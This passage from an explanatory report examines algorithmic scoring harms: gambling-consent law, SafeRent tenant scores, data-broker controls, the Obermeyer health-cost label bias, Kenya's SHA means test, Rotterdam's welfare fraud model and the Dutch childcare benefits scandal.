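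The company argued that RTM had consented. The High Court rejected this defence in January 2025. The judge found that although RTM's deliberate actions indicated consent, addiction had impaired RTM's ability to choose freely, so the consent fell below the legal standard. On this reasoning, all the company's disputed activities were unlawful.

The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in April 2026. According to the summary of its judgment, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer signified agreement by a statement or other clear action, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what the customer was thinking. The court held that neither the customer's vulnerability nor the company's knowledge that the customer is a problem gambler is relevant to this test.

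The court also held that the judge was wrong to treat the profiling as necessarily unlawful, and was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalized marketing. But it did not declare the company's conduct lawful, and sent the case back to the High Court. Customers like RTM may also have another argument. The lawyers Leiu, Corner and Mant note that vulnerability may still matter under the separate fairness requirement in data protection law, particularly where a company knew or ought to have known about it.

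The objective test is easy to defend as law, since a website operator can't know the state of mind of everyone who clicks a button. It also shows why consent is a poor safeguard here, since a person who can't stop placing bets is unlikely to decline the offers. A fairness rule makes the company responsible, and the company holds the betting records and can check them for signs of addiction.

### Using betting records to protect customers

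A gambling company's account records can help it find customers in trouble. A model can use signs such as rising deposits, long sessions at night and attempts to win back losses. It is often trained to predict self-exclusion, which is when a customer asks the company to block their account. Self-exclusion is a proxy for addiction, and it misses people with an addiction who never ask to be blocked.

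A Norwegian randomized trial provides some of the best evidence on whether contacting such customers helps. For *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (2019), Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues worked with the state-owned company Norsk Tipping. From the 0.5% of customers who spent the most in a year, they formed 1,003 groups of three similar people. One member of each group got a phone call about their spending, another got a letter, and the third got nothing. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses, calculated from the amount staked and the company's average margin, fell by 29% after a call, 15% after a letter and 3% without contact.

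This is good evidence that the phone call worked, but it is little evidence about machine learning, because the researchers selected people by total spending, which needs no model. The results also cover only bets with one company, and some customers may have gambled elsewhere instead. A marketing department could have used the same list of top spenders to offer them free bets.

Britain's Gambling Commission requires online gambling companies to watch for signs of harm and to stop marketing to customers who show strong ones. But each company defines what counts as a strong sign in its own procedures, so it sets the threshold above which it must give up revenue. A regulator could check the threshold by asking how many of the customers who lose the most fall below it and still receive offers.

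### SafeRent and housing vouchers

Scores can also exclude people. SafeRent Solutions sells US landlords a score meant to show how risky it would be to rent to an applicant. The score draws on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent. SafeRent gave Mary Louis, a Black woman applying for a flat in Massachusetts, a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her. Louis had references from earlier landlords showing years of rent paid on time, and a housing voucher, under which a public agency pays much of a poor tenant's rent directly to the landlord. Her application failed, and in 2022 she became a lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against SafeRent.

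The plaintiffs alleged that the score did not account for a tenant's voucher. If the rent is $2,000 a month and the voucher pays $1,400, the landlord depends on the tenant for only $600. A score calculated as if the tenant owed the full $2,000 overstates the landlord's risk, even if the credit file is accurate. The plaintiffs argued that the score therefore disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic voucher holders, who tend to have lower credit scores for reasons that include past discrimination.

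In November 2024 a federal judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. For five years, SafeRent may not score applicants who use vouchers, or recommend accepting or declining them, unless an independent organization has validated the score for those applicants. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. It said that its scores complied with the law and that litigation was taking time and money from its main business. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score discriminated or how many applicants lost homes because of it.

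The settlement removes the score but not the credit report, so a landlord can still reject a voucher holder for an old medical debt. But without a score, the landlord has to read the file, where a reference or a voucher might help the applicant. The vendor could address the alleged fault directly by predicting losses only on the tenant's own share of the rent, and by testing those predictions on voucher holders before selling them.

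### Controls on who gets the data

Epsilon's settlement required several controls on buyers. The company must search public sources, including enforcement agencies' websites, for signs that a client is a fraud, and review clients' letters, by sampling if necessary. These checks are worth having, but Epsilon's staff would have learned little from them. They had already read the letters and circulated news of enforcement action against their own clients. Vetting failed because people who earned more when the sale went through could decide to ignore the warning signs.

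The agreement partly addresses this. It puts a senior executive with some independence from management in charge of compliance, and requires incentives and discipline that encourage staff to comply. The government could charge Epsilon $10,000 for each day a measure failed, or about $9 million over the full 30 months. However, many of the duties apply only where "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate". The compliance reports are also confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the controls have stopped any sales to fraudsters. A data broker that wants to convince them could publish how many buyers it has refused, and base none of its vetting staff's pay on sales.

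A buyer may also show the broker an honest letter and send a different one. The Department of Justice agreement calls for checks that the letters a client sends match those Epsilon reviewed, but it doesn't specify a method. The usual method in direct marketing is seeding, in which the broker adds invented people to the list at addresses it controls, so that it receives what the buyer sends. If a letter comes from a company that never bought the list, somebody has passed the list on.

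Seeding can catch even partial copying. If a buyer resells a random tenth of a list that contains 20 decoys, the chance that the copy includes at least one decoy is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the broker learns of the misuse only after real people have also received the letter. A buyer who uses the names to train a private model may never write to the decoys.

Another control is to ban sensitive segments, such as lists of elderly sweepstakes players or people in financial distress. A ban stops the crudest trade, in which sellers openly advertise lists of vulnerable people. It does much less to restrict response models, which can select the same people without naming the group. Epsilon's models, for example, could find "opportunity seekers" from their purchases. A more useful ban would also cover training data. Brokers could not build models from replies to deceptive offers, and they would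 have to withdraw any model already trained on them. They would also have to record where each label in the data came from.

Tiered access, which gives different users different amounts of detail, might be needed for a catalogue proposed in June 2026. In *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework*, Ben, Rahav and colleagues (2026) propose a shared catalogue of the psychological weaknesses that scammers exploit. They work for Charm Security, a fraud-prevention company, and model the catalogue on the public one in which security researchers list software flaws. Each entry would break a scam down into its scenario, the psychological pressure it applies and the person the scammer pretends to be, and would include suggested responses, such as delaying a payment. A severity score from 0 to 10 would take account of the victim's state and susceptibility.

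A bank could use such an entry to interrupt a scam while the customer is still on the phone, but a scammer could use it to choose what to say. Ben and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose tiered access as part of the framework's governance, but they leave empirical validation to future work.

Details of a software flaw become much less useful to an attacker once engineers repair it and users install the repair. Nobody can repair loneliness or a tendency to trust officials in the same way, so a published entry might stay useful to scammers for decades. General descriptions of scams can probably be public, since scammers already know them, but a score for how susceptible a particular customer is should stay with the people trying to protect that customer. The Epsilon case shows the risk of relying on tiers alone, because a large company with many legitimate clients would probably qualify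 for a high one.

### What US law covers

US rules depend heavily on what a buyer does with the data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports used to help decide whether someone gets credit, insurance, a job or a home, including tenant-screening reports such as SafeRent's. The seller must have a legally permitted purpose for supplying the report, and the person can see and dispute it. Many marketing lists fall outside the act even when they contain similar facts, so people often have more rights over a report sold to a landlord than over a list of likely victims.

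In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, proposed treating many more data brokers as credit-reporting companies. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025. A 2024 federal law bars brokers from selling sensitive data to countries that the US regards as adversaries, but it does not cover sales to domestic fraudsters. Prosecutors can still charge a broker with fraud if they can prove that its staff knew what the buyers were doing. In Epsilon's case, much of that evidence came from employees' emails, and sellers who put less in writing may be harder to convict.

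Some states go further. California lets residents use a state website to send one deletion request to every registered data broker, so they don't have to find and write to hundreds of companies. Brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026. People still have to know about the website, and someone with dementia who answers every prize letter may need a relative to make the request.

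Protections against discrimination, by contrast, have been weakening. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex, age and income from public assistance. For decades, regulators also applied it to practices with an unjustified disparate impact, meaning those that unintentionally harmed a protected group more than others. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules. Under that reading of the act, a borrower harmed by a biased score would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate.

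Housing law is harder for an agency to change. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and private plaintiffs can bring them without the government's help, as Louis did against SafeRent.

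## Choosing what the model predicts

Once an organization has decided what a high score will lead to and who may see it, its developers have to choose the label the model will predict. This choice usually matters more than the choice of algorithm. Training fits the model to the labels, which are whatever staff happened to record. If those records differ from what the decision is about, a better algorithm will reproduce the difference more closely.

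Suppose two patients have the same heart disease and each needs $10,000 of treatment next year. One lives near the hospital and gets all of it. The other works shifts, has no car and gets $6,000 worth. A model that predicts spending perfectly would give the second patient a score 40% lower, and a test of its accuracy would show no error. A hospital that used the score to find its sickest patients would pass over the second patient, who is just as ill as the first.

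### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this fault in a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply similar tools to about 200 million Americans a year. Outsiders can seldom study such products in detail, but the researchers had the features, the label, the scores and the later outcomes for patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The patients included 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white.

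The model used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted spending was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The model treated both groups alike when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and nearly 18% of those above the automatic threshold, so an auditor who checked only each group's share would also have been reassured.

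The researchers found the gap by comparing the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The chain of causes starts with access to care. Everyone in the study had insurance, but patients, especially poor ones, may still lack transport, time off work or childcare. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

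Black patients got less care than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so they cost $1,801 less per year. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The model learned these spending patterns from the claims, so it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. As with the appointment scores, leaving race out of the features did not prevent this. A lower score made a patient less likely to reach the threshold and get a nurse.

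To show how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the 97th-percentile cutoff for automatic identification with sicker Black patients below it. They continued until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure is best read as an upper estimate, because the simulation relied on patients' later health, which can't be known in advance, and never moved a sick white patient above the cutoff.

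For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data. All three used the same method, excluded race, and differed only in the label they predicted. The researchers then looked at the top 3% of scores among the remaining patients.

| Label | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found there | Black patients in the top 3% |
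|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Each model was still reasonably good at finding the outcomes it was not trained on, so a hospital could have defended any of the three on accuracy. The developer had reasons to choose cost, since these programmes are partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes mainly work by preventing crises that put people in hospital, so even a finance director might have preferred the avoidable-cost label.

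Doctors, who made many of the final decisions, corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the features and the training process but replaced cost as the prediction target with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

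### Practice since 2019

That result shows that the repair worked on the developer's data. The article describes including the improvements in a later version of the product only as a goal, so it does not establish what hospitals went on to use. For Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, a reporter asked eight of the top US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries for comment, and all of them declined.

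Some of the same researchers went on to help dozens of insurers, hospitals, technology companies and regulators look for similar faults. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, their guide to this work, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report that badly chosen labels caused bias far more often than unrepresentative training data did. Organizations that work with auditors are not a random sample of the industry, so this finding doesn't show how many scores have the fault, but it suggests that the 2019 case was not unique.

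In 2024, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* noted that there was still no agreed quantitative method for regularly checking whether health models already in use are biased. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) write in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that researchers have mostly tried to adjust models and thresholds, and have made few substantial efforts to correct the underlying health data.

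### Predicting income in Kenya

In the American case, the model accurately predicted the wrong thing. The model for Kenya's public health insurance is meant to predict something much closer to what the decision should be based on, but it does so poorly for the poorest people.

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced an older insurance fund in October 2024. Employers deduct 2.75% of a salaried worker's gross pay, but about 83% of workers are in the informal economy and have no payslip. Their households owe 2.75% of household income "as determined by a means testing tool", according to a High Court judgment (Kenya Law, 2025). The minimum is 300 Kenyan shillings (KSh) a month, a little over two US dollars.

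The tool is a proxy means test, a method that World Bank economists helped develop in the 1990s. It estimates how well off a household is from traits that an official can observe. SHA had published a formula without saying what went into it. Reporters from Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian requested the details, and SHA supplied most of them after the Ombudsman ordered it to respond. The reporters used this material to rebuild the model, and Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) summarizes their investigation.

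The developers trained the model on a 2021 survey of 17,000 households. The label is the logarithm of consumption per person, meaning the value of everything the household uses. Economists often prefer consumption to income because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings. The 43 features include the material of the roof, the type of toilet and whether anyone owns a radio. The model is a linear regression, which multiplies each answer by a weight and adds up the results:

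predicted log consumption = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Each x is an answer, such as 1 for owning a radio and 0 for not owning one, and each b is the weight that fits the survey best. Urban and rural households have separate weights.

Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical farming couple with two children. A phone adds KSh2,970 to their predicted income and secondary schooling adds KSh1,667, while an iron roof subtracts KSh1,710. The predicted total is KSh18,500 a month, but the family makes KSh11,000 after a bad harvest. At 2.75% of income, they would owe about KSh509 instead of KSh303. None of the questions can detect a bad harvest, because a family keeps its phone and its schooling in a bad year.

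On average, errors of this kind overcharge poor households and undercharge rich ones. When a regression explains only part of the variation, its predictions are less spread out than the true values. On average, a household's predicted distance from the mean is its real distance multiplied by R², the share of variation that the model explains. Lighthouse Reports measured an R² of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. If the rural figure holds on the logarithmic scale, a household that consumes a third of the typical amount will on average get a prediction of about 60% of the typical amount, because (1/3)^0.46 ≈ 0.60. Its charge would be 1.8 times too high.

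The reporters tested their model on survey households held back from training. It overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and was right for 16%, while it underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest. The model placed 39% of households in the poorest 40% above that group, and more than half of those in the poorest quarter too high. It did worse on poor households with features unusual among the poor, such as electricity or a head who had finished secondary school. One couple in the survey sometimes skipped meals but had a radio and a covered toilet, and they would have been charged more than 2.5 times what they should have been.

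These figures come from a reconstruction. SHA did not release its weights and may have added steps the reporters could not see, and people may answer differently when registering than in a survey. However, academics at three universities reviewed the reconstruction, and the pull towards the middle comes from the method itself, so changing a few weights would not remove it. The investigation did not test whether another way of setting charges would work better.

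The designers knew about the problem. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told Africa Uncensored that the government had to choose between assessing the rich correctly and assessing the poor correctly, and chose the rich. He reasoned that a rich person charged too little will never complain, whereas a poor person charged too much can appeal. Relying on appeals leaves the work of correcting the model to the people with the least time and money. One woman in Nairobi, who struggled to pay while pregnant, appealed and was refused without a reason.

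Days before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight told the government that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey contained too few very poor households and predated several economic shocks. IDinsight proposed sorting households into broad income tiers and then into narrower bands, and estimated that this would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. Lighthouse Reports rebuilt that version and found that it put 47% in the right band, against 54% for the original, and overcharged a larger share of low-income households. It is unclear whether SHA ever used the revised version. In November 2025 the authority told the reporters it was still using the original.

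### The government's reply

SHA defended the tool within days of the investigation. Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* that the authority called proxy means testing a recognized method that countries such as Colombia and Indonesia also use. It argued that the old fund was the unfair one, because its flat fees took up to 5% of an informal worker's income and as little as 0.17% of a high earner's. It also pointed to full subsidies for the destitute, payment by instalments and an appeals process that it was simplifying.

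Its main evidence was that 92% of informal households are assessed at KSh850 a month or less, with 45% between KSh300 and KSh500 and 47% between KSh501 and KSh850. These figures don't show whether the charges are right, because a household that should pay KSh300 but is told to pay KSh800 still counts among the 92%. The figures also imply that at least 54% of assessed households owe more than the KSh500 that informal workers paid under the old fund. Some can presumably afford it, but SHA would have to compare its predictions with measured incomes to show how many.

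The criticism of the old flat fee is fair, and it also applies to part of the new scheme. A household has to earn about KSh10,900 a month before 2.75% of its income reaches the KSh300 minimum. Unless the government covers its contribution, a household that earns KSh5,000 a month pays 6% of its income, even if the model is perfectly accurate.

Politicians had promised changes long before the investigation appeared. In February 2025 Deputy President Kithure Kindiki promised to "relook at and adjust" the tool, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *DP Kindiki Reveals Fresh Review of SHA Contributions After MPs' Outcry* (2025), and The Standard quoted a promise of "a new tool". In May 2026 SHA was still saying it would refine the tool as more household data came in, according to Nyambura's *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (2026). Africa Check's *What Does It Mean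 to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), from late November, describes the means test as still in use.

President William Ruto told parliament that month that 33.7 million people had registered, but far fewer pay. According to Africa Check, SHA's report for the period to March 2026 lists 12.6 million informal-sector members and 4.2 million salaried ones, with only 4.78 million active contributors. If nearly all the salaried members were paying through their employers, only about one in twenty informal members was paying. Wrong charges may be one reason, but people may also choose not to pay because they distrust the scheme or don't expect to need a hospital.

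### How to test a label

The first step is to name the quantity the decision should be based on, before looking at what the database contains. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues call this quantity the ideal target and the recorded label the actual target. To help an emergency department decide whom to see first, they asked doctors and nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, then translated the answers into diagnoses and test results. Judged by these criteria, the existing triage score detected critical conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients.

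The next step is to write down how the label differs from that quantity, and for which people. The first four rows below follow examples in the playbook.

| Decision | Quantity it needs | Recorded label | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a care manager | Future health needs | Total spending | Some patients get less care for the same illness |
| Who is seen first in an emergency | A condition that needs immediate attention | Nurse's rating and expected use of resources | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
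| Who will skip an appointment | A choice not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients could not get there |
| Who needs preventive care | Start of a disease | A diagnosis code on a bill | Coding depends on the doctor, hospital and insurer |
| What a Kenyan household pays | What it can afford now | Consumption in a 2021 survey | Harvests fail and jobs end |

Other labels are inaccurate because of how officials create them. Cases labelled as fraud may include honest mistakes, and a label may rest on a caseworker's subjective judgement, as in Amsterdam.

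The tester then needs an independent measure that does not share the label's fault. In the care-management study, blood pressure and laboratory results could serve because they do not depend on how much a hospital charged. The tester sorts people into bands by score and plots the average of the independent measure in each band, separately for each group. If the averages for two groups differ at the same score, that score means different things for them. The gap matters most at the threshold, where people gain or lose a place. Repeating the test with several measures is worthwhile because no single one captures something as broad as health.

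This comparison would miss the central fault in Kenya, because it averages overcharged poor households together with better-off households that have the same score. A well-fitted regression is right on average for each such group. When the score sets an amount of money, the tester should also group people by their true income and check the errors in each group, as the reporters did.

If the label fails, the developer can keep the features and the training method and retrain on several alternatives. The results should show who would be selected under each label and what share of each relevant outcome that group accounts for, as in the table of three models above. Sometimes the developer can avoid a proxy altogether. The playbook cites a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that hired guards by height and weight when the job required strength, which it could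 have tested. If no available label comes close enough, the remaining options are to collect better data or to stop using the score.

All of this depends on an independent measure, and often there isn't a good one. Even a chronic condition enters the records only after a patient sees a doctor. People with poor access to care therefore have more undiagnosed illness, and the true gap in the care-management study was probably wider than the measured one. In Kenya, the model exists because income records are lacking. SHA could collect the missing measure on a small scale by visiting a random sample of households soon after assessment and recording what they consume.

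When testers cannot get even a sample, they can still calculate how much the result depends on unobserved data. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints an article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus that recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis. For example, two groups with equal scores may each average four recorded illnesses, which makes the score look fair. If doctors have missed a quarter of the illnesses in the first group and none in the second, the true averages are 5.3 and 4. Testers can repeat this calculation for every plausible rate of missed diagnosis and report the range of rates at which the score no longer looks fair.

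The range is only as good as the guess about what is plausible. For reoffending, nobody has a reliable record of the crimes that didn't lead to an arrest. A court that uses a reoffending score can check whether it predicts arrest equally well for different groups, but it can't tell from arrest records whether people from different groups with the same score reoffend at the same rate.

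## Choosing the data: fraud scores for welfare recipients

Welfare agencies have much the same gap in their records as the courts, because they know who broke the rules only among the people they have investigated. But they know a lot about claimants' hardships, because people who apply for benefits have to tell officials about debts, illness, a separation or months without work. If a developer puts this information into a fraud model, the risk score can rise with the problems that benefits are supposed to relieve.

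### Rotterdam's records

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to help choose whom to investigate. The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, which explains how reporters spent nearly two years obtaining the source code and then the trained model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but it sent a web file with charts of each feature. The file's code turned out to contain the data, without names or postcodes.

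The training data covered people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label included unintentional breaches, so the model had no way to separate someone who forgot to report a week's work from someone who had hidden a job for years.

The fraud score used 315 features. Some were typical of a benefits file, such as age, sex, marital status, neighbourhood and the number of days a person had been in financial difficulty. About 20 concerned language, and others were caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a claimant's appearance. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) also lists the length of the person's last relationship, their ability to influence others, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports. A caseworker might note a claimant's low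 self-esteem so that a colleague would be gentle, and the same note would then go into a fraud score.

The model was a gradient boosting machine, a series of decision trees. A tree sorts people by applying tests to their features, such as whether the person is a woman or has lived at the same address for more than a year. Each of Rotterdam's trees applied up to nine tests and assigned the person a number. The first tree makes a rough prediction, the second is trained to correct the first's mistakes, and so on through 500 trees. The model combines the numbers and scales the result to a score between 0 and 1. A feature can raise one person's score and barely affect another's, because its effect depends on the person's other features. This makes the model hard to explain to claimants and to the officials who have to write to them.

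Each year the city ranked its welfare recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of those at the top. Some had to show bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. Small errors led to lower benefits, large repayment demands or the end of payments. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, hundreds of people lost their benefits after the model selected them. One Moroccan-born mother of two said that repeated investigations, which found nothing wrong, had harmed her health.

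Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud. The city also investigated a random sample and found some breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, the model would raise that share to around 32%. In 1,000 investigations, it would find about 105 more breaches than random selection, and about 685 of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the model's performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, because 105 extra cases is a noticeable difference, but it is a small gain for a system that used 315 pieces of information about every claimant, and the extra cases include honest mistakes.

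### Scoring each person twice

The reporters wanted to know which traits raised a person's score. They first compared the groups in the training data as they were, counting a person as flagged if their score was in the top 10%. A model passes this test, called statistical parity, if it flags the same share of both groups:

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

If the shares differ, the reason could be sex itself or something that goes with it. The women in the data might be younger, for example, and the model might be reacting to their age. The reporters therefore made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and ran both copies through the model. Each person got two scores, and only the recorded sex could explain the difference between them. This second test holds all the other characteristics, C, constant:

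P(flagged | woman, C = c) = P(flagged | man, C = c)

They repeated the procedure for the other features. Where several features had to change together, such as being a parent and the number of children, they changed them as a set.

| Trait | Comparing the groups as they were | Changing only the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Dutch, on all the related features | – | 2.22 times as likely to get a flag |
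| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Financial difficulties | More than twice as likely | – |
| Having children | Almost 1.7 times the average rate | 1.09 times the average rate, with one child |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher, and 1.25 times as likely to get a flag |
| Being young | Scores fell steadily with age | Average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559 |

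The results for parenthood and sex show why both tests are useful. The model flagged parents far more often than other people, but making someone a parent on paper changed little, so most of the gap came from other things parents have in common, such as having been in a relationship. Changing a man to a woman on paper raised the chance of being flagged by more than the gap between real women and men, because women's other features partly offset the effect. One possible reason is that the women spoke better Dutch.

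The effects of different traits also added up. A mother with financial difficulties was almost three times as likely to be flagged as a man with the opposite characteristics, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. Some of the effects had no sensible basis, even as grounds for suspicion. The language feature had codes for 265 languages, but many claimants had the code 0, which the city could not explain, and the model flagged them more often than average.

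Language matters most here because it is a proxy for origin, though an imperfect one. Some people born in Rotterdam read poorly, and some American migrants speak no Dutch, but few of those Americans are on welfare. Nationally, 51% of people receiving municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background, and 9% have a Western one. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has said that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Rotterdam's audit office had also warned about the Dutch-fluency feature.

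The experiment shows which traits changed the model's scores, but not whether those changes were justified. Lighthouse Reports had no labels for the people in the data, so the reporters could not check whether, say, young claimants broke the rules more often than older ones. A model built to predict risk will give higher scores to groups whose risk really is higher. Changing one trait at a time can also produce very rare combinations, such as a 65-year-old man with a newborn baby. The reporters repeated their tests on artificial data that resembled the real records and mostly got similar results. They examined only the last version of the model, from 2020 and 2021, although about 70% of its features were also in the first version.

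Rotterdam could have found much of this itself. Its code included a script to check whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status made up too much of the top tenth of risk scores. The handbook for the city's data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Officials changed the selection of features four times and suspended the model in 2021, after other internal assessments found bias that they could not remove. They accepted the reporters' overall findings and concluded that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

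### How past suspicion gets into the training data

A fraud model's training data can include labels only for people whom somebody chose to investigate. Rotterdam chose some at random and others because of anonymous tips. It also ran "theme" investigations of whole groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city trained its model on the combined results.

An invented example shows how the choice of whom to investigate can skew the scores, even if every investigator is fair. Suppose that 20% of women and 20% of men on welfare have broken a rule. The city investigates 100 women after tips from people who know them, and finds a breach in 60 cases. It also investigates 100 men by going through a neighbourhood, and finds a breach in 20. The breach rate in the records is three times as high for women as for men, only because the city selected them differently. A model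 trained on these records will give women higher scores.

The model then selects more women, and because Rotterdam retrained it every year, their results go into the next year's training data. This feedback loop can worsen or reduce the original error, depending on whom the city investigates and what it finds. If the city investigates flagged women and finds breaches in only 20% of cases, the new labels will gradually lower women's scores. The model can't correct itself in this way for a group it wrongly rates as safe, because nobody investigates that group and so there are no new labels.

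The loop does get worse if investigators look harder at people with high scores. A home visit will reveal small breaches that a check of bank statements would miss, and in Rotterdam a small breach counted as "yes fraud". The loop also gets worse if a developer treats everyone the agency never investigated as honest, because a group that gets twice as many checks will then appear to commit twice as much fraud.

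Two other faults in Rotterdam's data came from the same source. About half the people in the training data had a breach on record, compared with 21% in the random sample, so scores were higher in the training data than among claimants in general. The training data also included only 52 claimants under 27. A representative dataset of that size would have included about 880, because this age group made up nearly 7% of the city's welfare recipients. Age was still by far the most important feature in the model. It is hard to see how 52 people, chosen by a mixture of methods, could support a rule about all the young claimants in a large city.

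A random sample breaks the feedback loop because people are selected regardless of past suspicion. Rotterdam already had such a sample and could have trained on it separately, or at least tested the model against it. However, random selection finds fewer breaches per investigation and requires the agency to investigate people it has no reason to suspect. A small sample also can't support a model with hundreds of features, though that may be a good reason to use fewer.

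### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the best-known Dutch case, the tax administration, which pays childcare benefit, wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019. It told them to repay all the benefit they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A discriminatory algorithm accounts for only part of what happened, though people often describe it as the whole cause.

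The tax administration introduced a machine-learning model in 2013, eight years after the first of these cases. The model gave benefit applications a risk score, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as one of several methods for selecting parents and says the extent of its role is unclear. The Dutch data protection authority and press criticized two of the model's features in particular, income and whether the applicant was a Dutch national.

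Income may have helped the model because mistakes in poor families' claims involved more money, which has little to do with honesty. The state paid between a third and 96% of the hourly cost of childcare, with the highest rates for the poorest families, so a poor family received more money for the same hours. Nationality is harder to defend, because foreigners who live in the country lawfully can claim childcare benefit, and whether a parent has a Dutch passport doesn't settle whether the claim is correct.

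Officials also singled out people of foreign background without using the model. A special anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and then treated their clients as suspects. In the case that first drew public attention, the tax administration classified 317 clients of one agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters in April 2014, although visits to its childminders had produced no evidence of fraud. Almost all of the 317 had dual nationality. The team assumed that 80% of the people in such a case were guilty, but never had figures to support this.

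The size of the debts resulted from the law and how officials and judges interpreted it. If a family received €10,000 but failed to pay €500 of the childcare costs it was supposed to cover itself, officials demanded the full €10,000 back, though they could have asked for a sum in proportion to the mistake. They demanded full repayment even for a missing signature. The 2005 act on means-tested benefits had no hardship clause, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld full repayment until October 2019. This strictness alone got about 8,000 parents into trouble. Officials also marked many parents as having acted with "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from the standard arrangement of paying what they could for two years and having the rest written off.

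A better model would have sent fewer innocent parents for review, but the parents it did select would have faced the same demands. A fairer repayment rule would have limited the harm to everyone, including parents selected by a tip or by the anti-fraud team. Anyone choosing data for a fraud score should therefore know what the agency does when it finds a small mistake.

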